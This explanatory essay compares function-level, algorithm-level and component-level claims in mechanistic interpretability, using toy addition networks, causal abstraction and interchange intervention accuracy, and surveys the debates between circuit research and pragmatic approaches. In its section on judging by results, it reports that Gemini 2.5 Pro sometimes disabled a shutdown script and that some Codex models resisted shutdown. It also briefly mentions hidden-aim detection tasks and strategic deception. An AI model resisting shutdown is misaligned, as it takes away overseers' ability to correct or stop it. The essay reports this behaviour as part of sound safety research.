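# Function-level claims in interpretability: what they lose in editability, falsifiability and actionable detail

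## Function-level and component-level claims about a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than by hand. Its builders know what they trained it to do and can inspect every weight, but they may not know how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

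Interpretability findings differ in how much of a network's mechanism they describe. A *function-level claim* states what a network represents or computes without naming the parts that do it, for example that a model adds numbers or represents the language of a text. A *component-level claim* states which parts carry out a computation, and how. An *algorithm-level claim* falls between the two and describes the intermediate steps and variables of a computation, with or without their location in the network. Function-level claims are attractive because they can remain true when engineers replace the architecture. Researchers disagree about whether a claim this abstract helps anyone change a model, predict its mistakes, or discover that the claim is wrong.

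### Two networks that add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that adds three numbers. A variant of this example with two networks shows how function-level and component-level claims differ. Both networks take a, b and c and output their sum. Network 1 first computes S = a + b and then adds c, while Network 2 first computes T = b + c and then adds a. Both give 9 on (2, 3, 4), and they agree on every other input because the order of addition doesn't change the sum, so no test that compares only their outputs can tell them apart.

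An experimenter with access to the networks' internals can also run each network on a second input, (6, 2, 1), and record the intermediate value. She then reruns the network on (2, 3, 4), overwriting its intermediate value with the recorded one.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value | S = a + b | T = b + c |
| Output on (2, 3, 4) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| Intermediate value on (6, 2, 1) | S = 8 | T = 3 |
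| Output on (2, 3, 4) after the swap | 8 + 4 = 12 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The claim "it adds three numbers" is true of both networks, but nobody could derive 12 or 5 from it. The algorithm-level claim "it forms a + b first" is enough to calculate the 12. To perform the swap, the experimenter also needs a component-level claim about where network 1 stores the value of S.

A claim that gives only a location has the opposite defect, because it leaves out what the part does. Someone who knows only that a certain spot in network 1 matters can predict that overwriting it will change the answer, but has no reason to expect 12. A good component-level claim covers both causal relevance (changing this part changes the behaviour) and causal role (what the part contributes to the computation), a distinction Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also make in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

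Many algorithms can compute the same function, and each can be physically implemented in many ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) illustrates this with networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task: four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting, since ten entries without a repeat must include all ten numbers. They coded each algorithm as a network and generated 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks reach at least 96% accuracy. A single function-level claim covers all 600 networks and each algorithm-level claim covers 100, but a component-level claim may have to be worked out again for each network.

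The difference between algorithms was detectable in their internal activity. Sun and Toneva scored pairs of algorithms on a scale where 1 means that a comparison of internal activity cannot tell them apart and 0 means that it always can. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. But Sun and Toneva knew the right answer in advance because they wrote the algorithms themselves, and researchers studying a network that has learned from data don't have that answer.

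### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers), called the *residual stream*, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and *MLP layers* transform the vector at each position separately. The network's *activations* are the numbers that all these parts produce on a given input.

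For a transformer to add two numbers, a and b, at different positions, some attention head has to move the value of a to b's position. An MLP layer can then combine the two values there. A researcher who identified the head, the MLP layer and the connection between them would have found a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task.

Engineers designed a network's heads and layers, but training may not divide the network's functions along those lines. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. One response is the *sparse autoencoder (SAE)*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.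 These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are not a unique set, as Hu and colleagues point out, so they are limited evidence of what the network's true parts are. A component-level claim can therefore be wrong about what a part does or about whether that part is a sensible unit to describe.

### How researchers look inside

Some methods only observe a network and others interfere with it. The standard observational tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose that network 1 in the toy example keeps b and c side by side in one vector until it needs them. A probe could easily learn to read b + c off that vector even though the network never computes that sum, and a careless researcher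 would then mistake network 1 for network 2. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the property by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network.

Interventions give more direct evidence of whether a network uses a component. In an *ablation*, the researcher removes or neutralises a component and observes how the output changes. Setting S to zero in network 1 changes the answer on (2, 3, 4) from 9 to 4, which is good evidence that S matters. Ablations are harder to interpret in larger networks. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later components partly made up for the loss of an attention head, by amounts that varied from input to input, so a small effect does not show that the head was unused.

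*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run, as in the swap above. The patch is an *interchange intervention* when researchers predict its result by making the same swap in a proposed algorithm. The prediction also needs an *alignment map*, a proposed translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. An example entry is "S is the vector at this layer and this position." In Geiger and colleagues' original example, the input is (1, 2, 3) and the intermediate sum comes from (4, 5, 6), so the predicted output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

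Trained networks can fall between these two cases. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) took GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers, and trained it further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They tried swaps at every layer and counted how often the network's output matched each algorithm's. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 the network had finished the sum. Between those layers, adding the first two numbers first matched better than adding the last two first, probably because information in GPT-2 flows only from left to right, so the first number is available at the second but the third is not. Even the better match was only partial. The network seemed to be at different stages of the sum on different inputs, so neither "network 1" nor "network 2" describes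 it correctly.

The hypothesis that the network adds three numbers with no intermediate steps did match perfectly at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model and remark that it leaves the network "still completely a black box". It scored perfectly because it had no internal structure that a swap could contradict. Every step a researcher adds to the hypothesis gives it another way to fail. Even their successful alignments locate a stored value only as a set of directions in the residual stream at some layer, and don't show which heads and MLP layers did the adding.

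### Marr's three levels

The British neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision in the 1970s, distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. The *computational* level describes the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementational* level describes how those steps are physically realised. Marr used a cash register as an example. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, lists the theory of addition as the computational level, the rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying as the algorithmic level, and wires and transistors as the implementational level.

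Function-level, algorithm-level and component-level claims roughly match Marr's three levels, though the fit is loosest at the top and bottom. Marr's top level includes why a system computes what it does, which a function-level claim can leave out. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identify that reason, for a language model, with its training objective of predicting the next token of a text. They report that R. Thomas McCoy, one of their number, and his colleagues had earlier used this objective to predict that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where frequency should be irrelevant. Counting the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The function-level claim that GPT-4 counts letters gives no reason to expect this gap.

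An attention head is software, unlike a transistor, and the same head can run on different chips. Marr's earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* describes four "nearly independent" levels, including one for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed and a separate one for the underlying hardware, so component-level claims belong at the level of mechanisms.

Claims about representation are also hard to classify. "This model represents the running total" is a function-level claim if it names no parts or steps, but Marr would have placed it at the second of his three levels, which covers both representations and algorithms. Davies and Khakzar split that level into the study of what a network represents and the study of what it does with those representations. The split is useful because evidence for a representation, such as a successful probe, may reveal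 nothing about the algorithm.

What each level describes also depends on the system being analyzed. Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applied the levels to machine learning before the present wave of interpretability work. As Davies and Khakzar describe it, the algorithm in that analysis is the procedure that trains the network, and the implementation is a set of design choices such as the architecture. This may help an engineer think about training, but it leaves out what the trained network has learned to do. Davies and Khakzar add that without some interpretation of the trained network, its "algorithm" is just the whole sequence of its arithmetic operations, an accurate but useless description.

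### Three tests for a claim

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This definition suggests two tests for a claim at any level, which are whether it helps researchers edit the network and whether it helps them predict its behaviour. A third test is whether any evidence could have refuted the claim.

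A claim passes the editing test if someone who accepts it can use it to choose a change to the network that alters the intended behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an engineer wants the first two numbers to count double, so that (2, 3, 4) gives 14. In network 1 she can double S, which gives 10 + 4 = 14, but doubling T in network 2 gives 2 + 14 = 16. She needs to know the algorithm to choose the edit and the location to carry it out. With only the function-level claim she could still retrain the network on new examples, so the extra detail should be judged by whether it achieves more than retraining would.

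Edits to language models are more ambitious. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or produces specified knowledge. *Localisation* means identifying the components or weights responsible for a behaviour or a stored fact. It seems like a natural first step towards unlearning, but whether it helps has to be tested empirically. *Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. For this, a researcher may need only a direction that represents the right concept, without an account of the circuit that produces or reads it.

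The prediction test is whether the claim predicts failures on new inputs, especially *out-of-distribution* ones, which are unlike those used to train the model or test the claim. Suppose both networks learned from numbers between 1 and 5, so the intermediate value never exceeded 10, and the component that stores it cannot go higher. Everything else works for larger numbers. Given (8, 7, 1), network 1 should store 15 but stores 10 and answers 11, while network 2 stores 8 and correctly answers 16. Given (1, 7, 8), network 1 answers 16 and network 2 answers 11. "It adds three numbers" predicts 16 in all four cases and is wrong in two. Predicting which two requires knowing both the order of the steps (an algorithm-level fact) and the storage limit (a component-level fact).

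A claim passes the refutation test if it specifies a result that would refute it, preferably before anyone runs the experiment. Function-level claims about outputs do well on this test, since a single wrong sum counts against "it adds three numbers". Function-level claims about representation are harder to refute. If someone holds that a model represents the running total "somewhere", a failed search in layer 6 proves little, because the total may be in layer 7 or in a form that the search could not detect. If the claim specifies a place, the swap on (2, 3, 4) must give 12, and any other result counts against the claim.

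Even then, the experimenter can choose inputs that fail to distinguish the hypotheses. If she takes the intermediate value from (1, 5, 3) instead of (6, 2, 1), network 1 gives 6 + 4 = 10 and network 2 gives 2 + 8 = 10, so the result fits both hypotheses. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, when several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence. A better input solves the problem here, but in a large network there may be no obvious solution. Sun and Toneva cite a result that circuits and algorithms have a many-to-many relation, so finding one does not determine the other. Partial success also makes a hypothesis harder to judge. Pîslar and colleagues ask what to make of one that gets 70% of its swaps right, which might be mostly correct or thoroughly misleading. If a claim doesn't specify a passing score, nearly any score can be treated as consistent with it.

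### When the parts are missing

These tests only work if the claim has meaning for the network being tested. "This attention head carries a to the position of b" is neither true nor false of a model without attention heads. "It forms a + b first" still applies to such a model, and we can still ask whether two models share a solution if we ask at the right level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same thing to a failure to distinguish between levels. It finds that networks with different circuits for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, share a single, more abstract algorithm.

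Geiger and colleagues tested one algorithm-level hypothesis on two architectures. Both networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences that contained "every", "no" and "not every". The hypothesis was that a network works out the relation between matching phrases and builds up from there to the whole sentence. One network was based on BERT, a transformer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that processes text in sequence. BERT reached 88% accuracy and showed part of the proposed structure, while the LSTM reached 46% and showed none of it. A hypothesis about BERT's attention heads could not have been tested on the LSTM, because this version had none.

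## Arguments for component detail and for function-level claims

Researchers who want component detail accept that their claims may not apply to the next architecture, because they can check a small part far more thoroughly than a whole network. Those who prefer function-level claims doubt that even many such checks would explain the whole network. Philosophers have had much the same dispute about psychology and the brain, and several of their arguments apply to neural networks almost unchanged.

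### Building up from small circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for studying networks one neuron and one connection at a time. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and hoped to do for networks what the microscope did for biology. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, which are directions in a layer's activations and often single neurons; weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

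Their best-developed example is the curve detector, a neuron in an early layer that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. Some of the evidence came from showing it images. Pictures generated to excite the neuron contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited it most. The neuron also responded to artificial drawings of curves, and when the researchers rotated an image, one detector stopped responding as the detector for the next angle started.

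The rest of the evidence came from the weights. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve detectors earlier in the network. The connection between two of them is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two detect curves at similar angles, the positive weights lie along a curve. An earlier detector for the opposite angle inhibits the later one. Later neurons use the curve detectors' output to detect circles and spirals. As a last check, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the result behaved much like the trained neurons. Knowing only that InceptionV1 detects curves would not have been enough to set those weights.

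Olah and colleagues thought it was very hard to say anything reliably true about the behaviour of a whole network. They suspected that this was why researchers asked whether an interpretability method was useful more often than whether its findings were true. A circuit of a dozen features is more manageable. Anyone who understands it should be able to predict what will happen when they edit a weight, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out the answer mathematically. Statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour. But Olah and colleagues suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break the broad statements down into narrow ones, and circuits could become an "epistemic foundation" for the field.

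That last step is the weakest part of the argument, because *Zoom In* offers it as a hope and contains some evidence against it. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, too many to interpret one by one. The evidence for similar circuits in different networks was also thin. The researchers had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in several vision models, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if different networks mostly did not share circuits, the field would have to pick a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

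### Functional analyses as sketches of mechanisms

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. For example, a child adds two long numbers by recalling single-digit sums and carrying. This explanation doesn't mention neurons. Philosophers call this kind of explanation a *functional analysis*. In the terms used for networks, it is an algorithm-level claim that doesn't give a location. In *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, Barrett describes a "received view", due mainly to Robert Cummins and Jerry Fodor, that sharply separates functional analysis from explanation by mechanisms. On this view, psychologists don't need neuroscientists to complete their explanations.

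Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure missing, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the gaps. In their view, psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanism, but psychologists leave out more of its structure. Piccinini's post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations".

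"It forms a + b and then adds c" is a sketch of network 1 in this sense. A researcher can fill it in by finding the parts that carry out each step. If no part of the network ever holds a + b, the sketch is false, however well it predicts the network's answers. This gives a philosophical reason to look for components even when an abstract description seems to work.

An incomplete explanation can still be correct. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) describes two scales that Craver had proposed for judging explanations. One runs from how a system could possibly work to how it actually works, and the other from a sketch to a complete model. "It forms a + b first" is only a sketch, but it is true of network 1. A full diagram of network 1 would be complete but false as an account of network 2. Weiskopf defends abstract models, arguing that some models of how people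 recognise and categorise objects describe no mechanism and still meet the standards for a good explanation.

The usual argument for keeping functional analysis separate is *multiple realisability*, the possibility that different physical systems carry out the same function. Sun and Toneva's 600 networks are an unusually clear example. An account of one network's weights does not fit the other 599, but "it sorts the list and checks the result" fits 400 of them, so an explanation of what those 400 have in common has to leave out the weights.

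This shows that the functional description is more general, but not that it is complete, because each of the 400 networks still sorts its list by some particular mechanism. Piccinini and Craver can accept the example and call the functional description a sketch that can be filled in 400 ways. But if the question was about sorting, they would find it harder to justify filling in the sketch for every network.

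Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure does not by itself make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. Rumana locates the difference in the task, provided that tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them. For example, Network 1 answers 11 to (8, 7, 1) because of the limit on what it can store. That answer is a mistake because the task is addition, not because of anything in a list of the network's parts. A person looking for failures has to know the task before looking at any component.

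### Which details improve an explanation

Even if a functional analysis is a sketch, Craver does not accept that every added detail improves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. He and David Kaplan argue more fully in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details improve an explanation. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, that is, why one thing happened instead of another.

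Whether a function-level or component-level description is better depends on the question. The new value of S is relevant to why network 1 answers 12 instead of 9 after the swap, but the limit on how large S can grow is not. That limit is the most important fact about the network when explaining why it answers 11 instead of 16 on (8, 7, 1). A researcher may have to study a component before she can know that its limit is relevant, so she will usually need to collect more detail than she reports.

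Philosophers still disagree about whether omitting detail from an explanation is only a convenience. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) argues that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation includes abstraction, because identifying the parts and relations that produce a general phenomenon means ignoring what varies from case to case.

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, give a more specific reason to leave out the parts. Sometimes a system's behavior results from its pattern of connections. Scientists can then describe that pattern with tools such as graph theory and work out how any system with the same pattern will behave. Their example comes from research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks.

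In one well-known motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z turns on only when both are active. A brief pulse of X ends before enough of Y's product has built up, so Z stays off. If X remains active, Z turns on after a delay, and when X stops, Z stops almost at once. The wiring therefore filters out short signals, and a biologist can derive this without knowing which genes are involved.

Olah and colleagues took the idea of motifs from the same field. In InceptionV1 they found a circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines the results, and they saw the same division into cases elsewhere. They suggested that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, though they expected researchers to need a stock of well-understood circuits first. So the leading advocates of component detail and the philosophers who defend abstraction ultimately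 want similar algorithm-level claims, which describe how something is organised without depending on particular neurons or genes. "It recognises dogs" doesn't describe any organisation, and Levy and Bechtel's argument doesn't support stopping there.

### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject building up from parts and want researchers to begin with large-scale properties of models. They compare AI models to weather systems, organisms and minds, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that a few of the components would not have. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

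The comparison with weather forecasting supports less than they take from it. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. These cells are larger parts, but the forecast still depends on an account of how they interact.

Their argument about length is harder to answer. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller in its place. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and they expect it to leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives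 the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to critics of the field, includes the related objection that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless.

This is a serious objection to the hope of a complete and readable account of a large model, but it does not support function-level claims as explanations, because they are even shorter and leave out more of the exceptions. In the earlier example, the claim "It adds three numbers" did not account for either wrong answer.

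Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that they don't need a complete explanation, because their alternative is mainly a means of control. They favour *representation engineering*, a programme that Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers using it study patterns of activity across many neurons rather than single neurons or circuits. An engineer might record a model's activations while it gives honest and dishonest answers, find a direction that separates the two, and then monitor or shift the activations along that direction. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used the approach to make models more honest, remove hazardous knowledge and resist adversarial attacks. They argue that engineers could set a safety objective and check it at this level without knowing how the model computes anything.

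They also point out that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and infer that individual components are less informative than the organisation between them. This inference is too quick, because the remaining layers may be compensating for the lost ones, as attention heads can. The observation does show that an engineer who disables one component cannot count on disabling the behaviour.

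Representation engineering is also less abstract than its advocates sometimes suggest. "The model represents honesty" is a function-level claim, but the engineer works with a particular direction in particular layers of one model. The method for finding that direction carries over to a new model more readily than the direction itself, which normally has to be found again.

### Judging by results

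Another group of researchers now judges work by what it achieves rather than by its level of description. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team wants its work to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, preferably within about ten years. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and most existing techniques worked poorly on it. Ambitious reverse-engineering had also made disappointing progress. The obstacles the team lists include the errors that remain when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations and the tendency of networks to compensate for damage.

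The team now organises its research around *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on present-day models that track progress towards a goal nobody can test yet. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether colleagues who haven't been told the aim can find it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives two reasons for this approach: researchers easily fool themselves without an objective test, and even a true finding may be useless, so the test should also resemble something that matters.

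The team concluded from its work on SAEs that it needed such tests. For much of 2024 it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a smaller error would let anyone do. It learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks. They often did worse than simpler methods, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team then reduced its work on them.

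Sometimes the simplest method requires no access to the network's internals. Google DeepMind describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal. When warned that it would be shut down before it could finish, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, although the behaviour could look like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. The confusion explanation is a function-level claim, and the result of changing the prompt supported it. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover every model.

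The team objects to detail that never has to pass a test outside interpretability, but it does not favour abstraction for its own sake. It would welcome a highly complex method that demonstrably worked, and it counts a mechanistic claim that correctly predicts the result of an intervention as a success.

Google DeepMind and Hendrycks also disagree about exceptions, although both have lost faith in complete reverse-engineering. The team sees a network as some legible structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it is willing to ignore the messy part or merely limit its effects. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of the danger lies in such exceptions. If they are right, a proxy task built around typical behaviour could give a reassuring result for a model that fails badly in unusual situations. The team acknowledges a version of this risk in its example of a lie detector that catches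 only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

### When the metric replaces the understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh argues that the pragmatic approach judges work by two standards, understanding and improvement on a chosen metric, but that in practice only the metric will count. Methods that look inside a model have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources. The projects that survive will be those that outperform their competitors, whether or not anyone learned something from them. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, presented by Anthropic in May 2026, which uses a language model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can trace the text to a particular part of the activation, and that the text may describe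 something the activation does not contain.

Yogesh offers one example and no figures on which projects laboratories have dropped, but the pragmatic essay gives this worry some support. In one of its model proxy tasks, researchers had to discover a hidden aim with access to the training data. A few of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, as the team concedes in a footnote. A team could therefore pass a test like this without understanding the model.

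Other critics object to choosing research by its expected payoff. The first commenter on Google DeepMind's essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a reply to the essay by interpretability researcher David Bau, uses the story of Venetian glassmaking to argue that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. The Google DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but believes too many researchers already do. It advises them to set a time limit before they start exploring, then look for a task that could confirm what they found. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that other researchers may need a different limit.

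The essay itself describes a successful team that works differently. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful mainly at the end of a project. One project Lindsey supervised began with the question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and went on for a month or two without a clear goal before producing something testable. Google DeepMind attributes the group's success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. Even so, a strict two-week limit would have ended that project.

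An OpenAI researcher defended detailed understanding more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the pragmatic essay appeared. The main argument is that future AI systems will probably differ from present ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Similarly, someone who repairs a program by changing settings until it works has no idea when it will break again, but may see the next failure coming if they understand the fault. The researcher concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest available tests of understanding, and takes this as a sign that there is plenty of measurable progress to make.

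A commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a confident answer to one question, the commenter argued, would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter added that if the ambitious approach aims only to be more reliable than simpler methods, it is unclear how it differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter seems right about the goal, but the two sides would still spend their time differently. An ambitious researcher will study a small model for years hoping to learn something general, whereas Google DeepMind demands an especially convincing justification for work on models as small as GPT-2.

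### Concreteness and validation

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) try to grade interpretability work by its usefulness without excluding exploratory research. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action here is a human decision that nobody would have made without the insight. Their definition is broader than Google DeepMind's aims because the goal can be a faster or more accurate model as well as a safer one.

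Orgad and colleagues grade actionability on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the action is specified. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions for implementing a change score high. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action works. Early research that described MLP layers as a store of keys and values scored low on both because it recommended no particular action. Other researchers later used it to design methods for editing facts in language models, and those methods score high on both. A low grade can therefore reflect how early a finding is, so it would be a poor reason to stop funding the research.

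Component detail does not by itself raise a result's rating on either scale. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what circuit research now offers developers, who need something more specific and legible to fix an error. The right level of explanation also depends on the reader. A developer may be able to use an account of individual components, while a doctor needs an explanation in terms of clinical features and a regulator needs a summary of the whole system.

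For work that changes a model's output, they propose comparing the result with ordinary methods such as prompting and further training. They also want evidence that the finding holds in other models, that the intervention leaves unrelated abilities alone, and that the components do what the explanation claims. This last requirement matters because a successful edit is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. An engineer can make a successful edit for a mistaken reason, and the edit would still score full marks on a scale that measured only success.

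### Four points of disagreement

Much of this dispute is about what will happen when people use the claims. On editing, Olah and colleagues expect someone who understands a circuit to know what changing its weights will do, while Hendrycks and Hiscott expect to control a model through its representations without finding the circuit. Google DeepMind would ask whether either method does better than a carefully written prompt, as would Orgad and colleagues.

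One side believes that detailed knowledge gives warning of failures, and the other believes that any explanation short enough to use will omit the cases that matter. The two sides are less clearly divided on falsifiability. A small circuit is easy to test, but researchers in causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, try to hold abstract claims to an equally strict standard. On generality, multiple realisability is a reason to expect abstract claims to hold across more models, whereas the circuits programme depends on similar parts, or at least similar motifs, forming in different networks.

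## Causal abstraction as a test of abstract claims

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one in less detail. Its supporters care less about how abstract a claim is than about whether researchers have used interventions to tie its variables to the network. On this view, the claim that a network computes a + b first can be refuted as readily as a claim about a single attention head, provided that someone proposes where the network stores the sum and then replaces it with the sum from another input.

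### Intervening and translating

The test that Geiger and colleagues set out in 2021 compares two causal models. The high-level model is the proposed algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one. For network 1, it contains the inputs a, b and c, the intermediate variable S = a + b, and the output S + c. The low-level model is the network itself, with neurons as its variables. The alignment map assigns a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm and translates their activations into a value for that variable.

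Write τ for the translation. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map if, for every input x and every intervention i that the map can translate,

τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), τ(i))

Here N(x, i) is the state of the network when it processes x under intervention i, and A is the corresponding state of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

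In the first section's swap on (2, 3, 4), the left side of the equation is network 1's output after the swap, translated as 12. For the right side, the experimenter translates the new activation as S = 8 and runs the algorithm, which also gives 12.

The algorithm can be much simpler than the network. In a real network, c might influence the neurons that store S and even correlate with their activity. The algorithm can still leave out that connection if swapping those neurons' activity changes the answer only through a + b. Geiger and colleagues contrast causal abstraction with attribution methods, which give each part of a network a single score for its contribution to the output but don't describe what the part does.

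### Scoring partial agreement

Networks that have learned realistic tasks rarely satisfy the equation in every case. Researchers therefore report *interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)*, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. In the version given by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the formula for swaps of one variable comes to

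IIA = (1/n) Σ [ τ(N(b, s)) = A(b, s) ]

The base input b is the one the network is processing, and the swapped-in value comes from the source input s. N(b, s) and A(b, s) are now only the final outputs after the swap. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and n is the number of input pairs tried.

Suppose the hypothesis is "a + b first" and the base input is always (2, 3, 4). The experimenter swaps each network's one intermediate value, which is S in network 1 and T in network 2.

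| Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1) | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| (1, 5, 3) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Network 1 scores 4/4 (100%) and network 2 scores 1/4 (25%). The false hypothesis scores a point on network 2 whenever a − c is the same in both inputs. This is true of 6.7% of all pairs of inputs made from the numbers 1 to 10, so a full test would easily distinguish the two networks. On a task with two equally common answers, a false hypothesis can score about 50% by chance, so an IIA of 60% would be weak evidence there.

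### Learning the map as a rotation

Early researchers in causal abstraction searched for the map from variables to neurons by trying one group of neurons after another, and assumed that each variable had its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search (DAS)*, which drops that assumption because one neuron often helps represent several variables.

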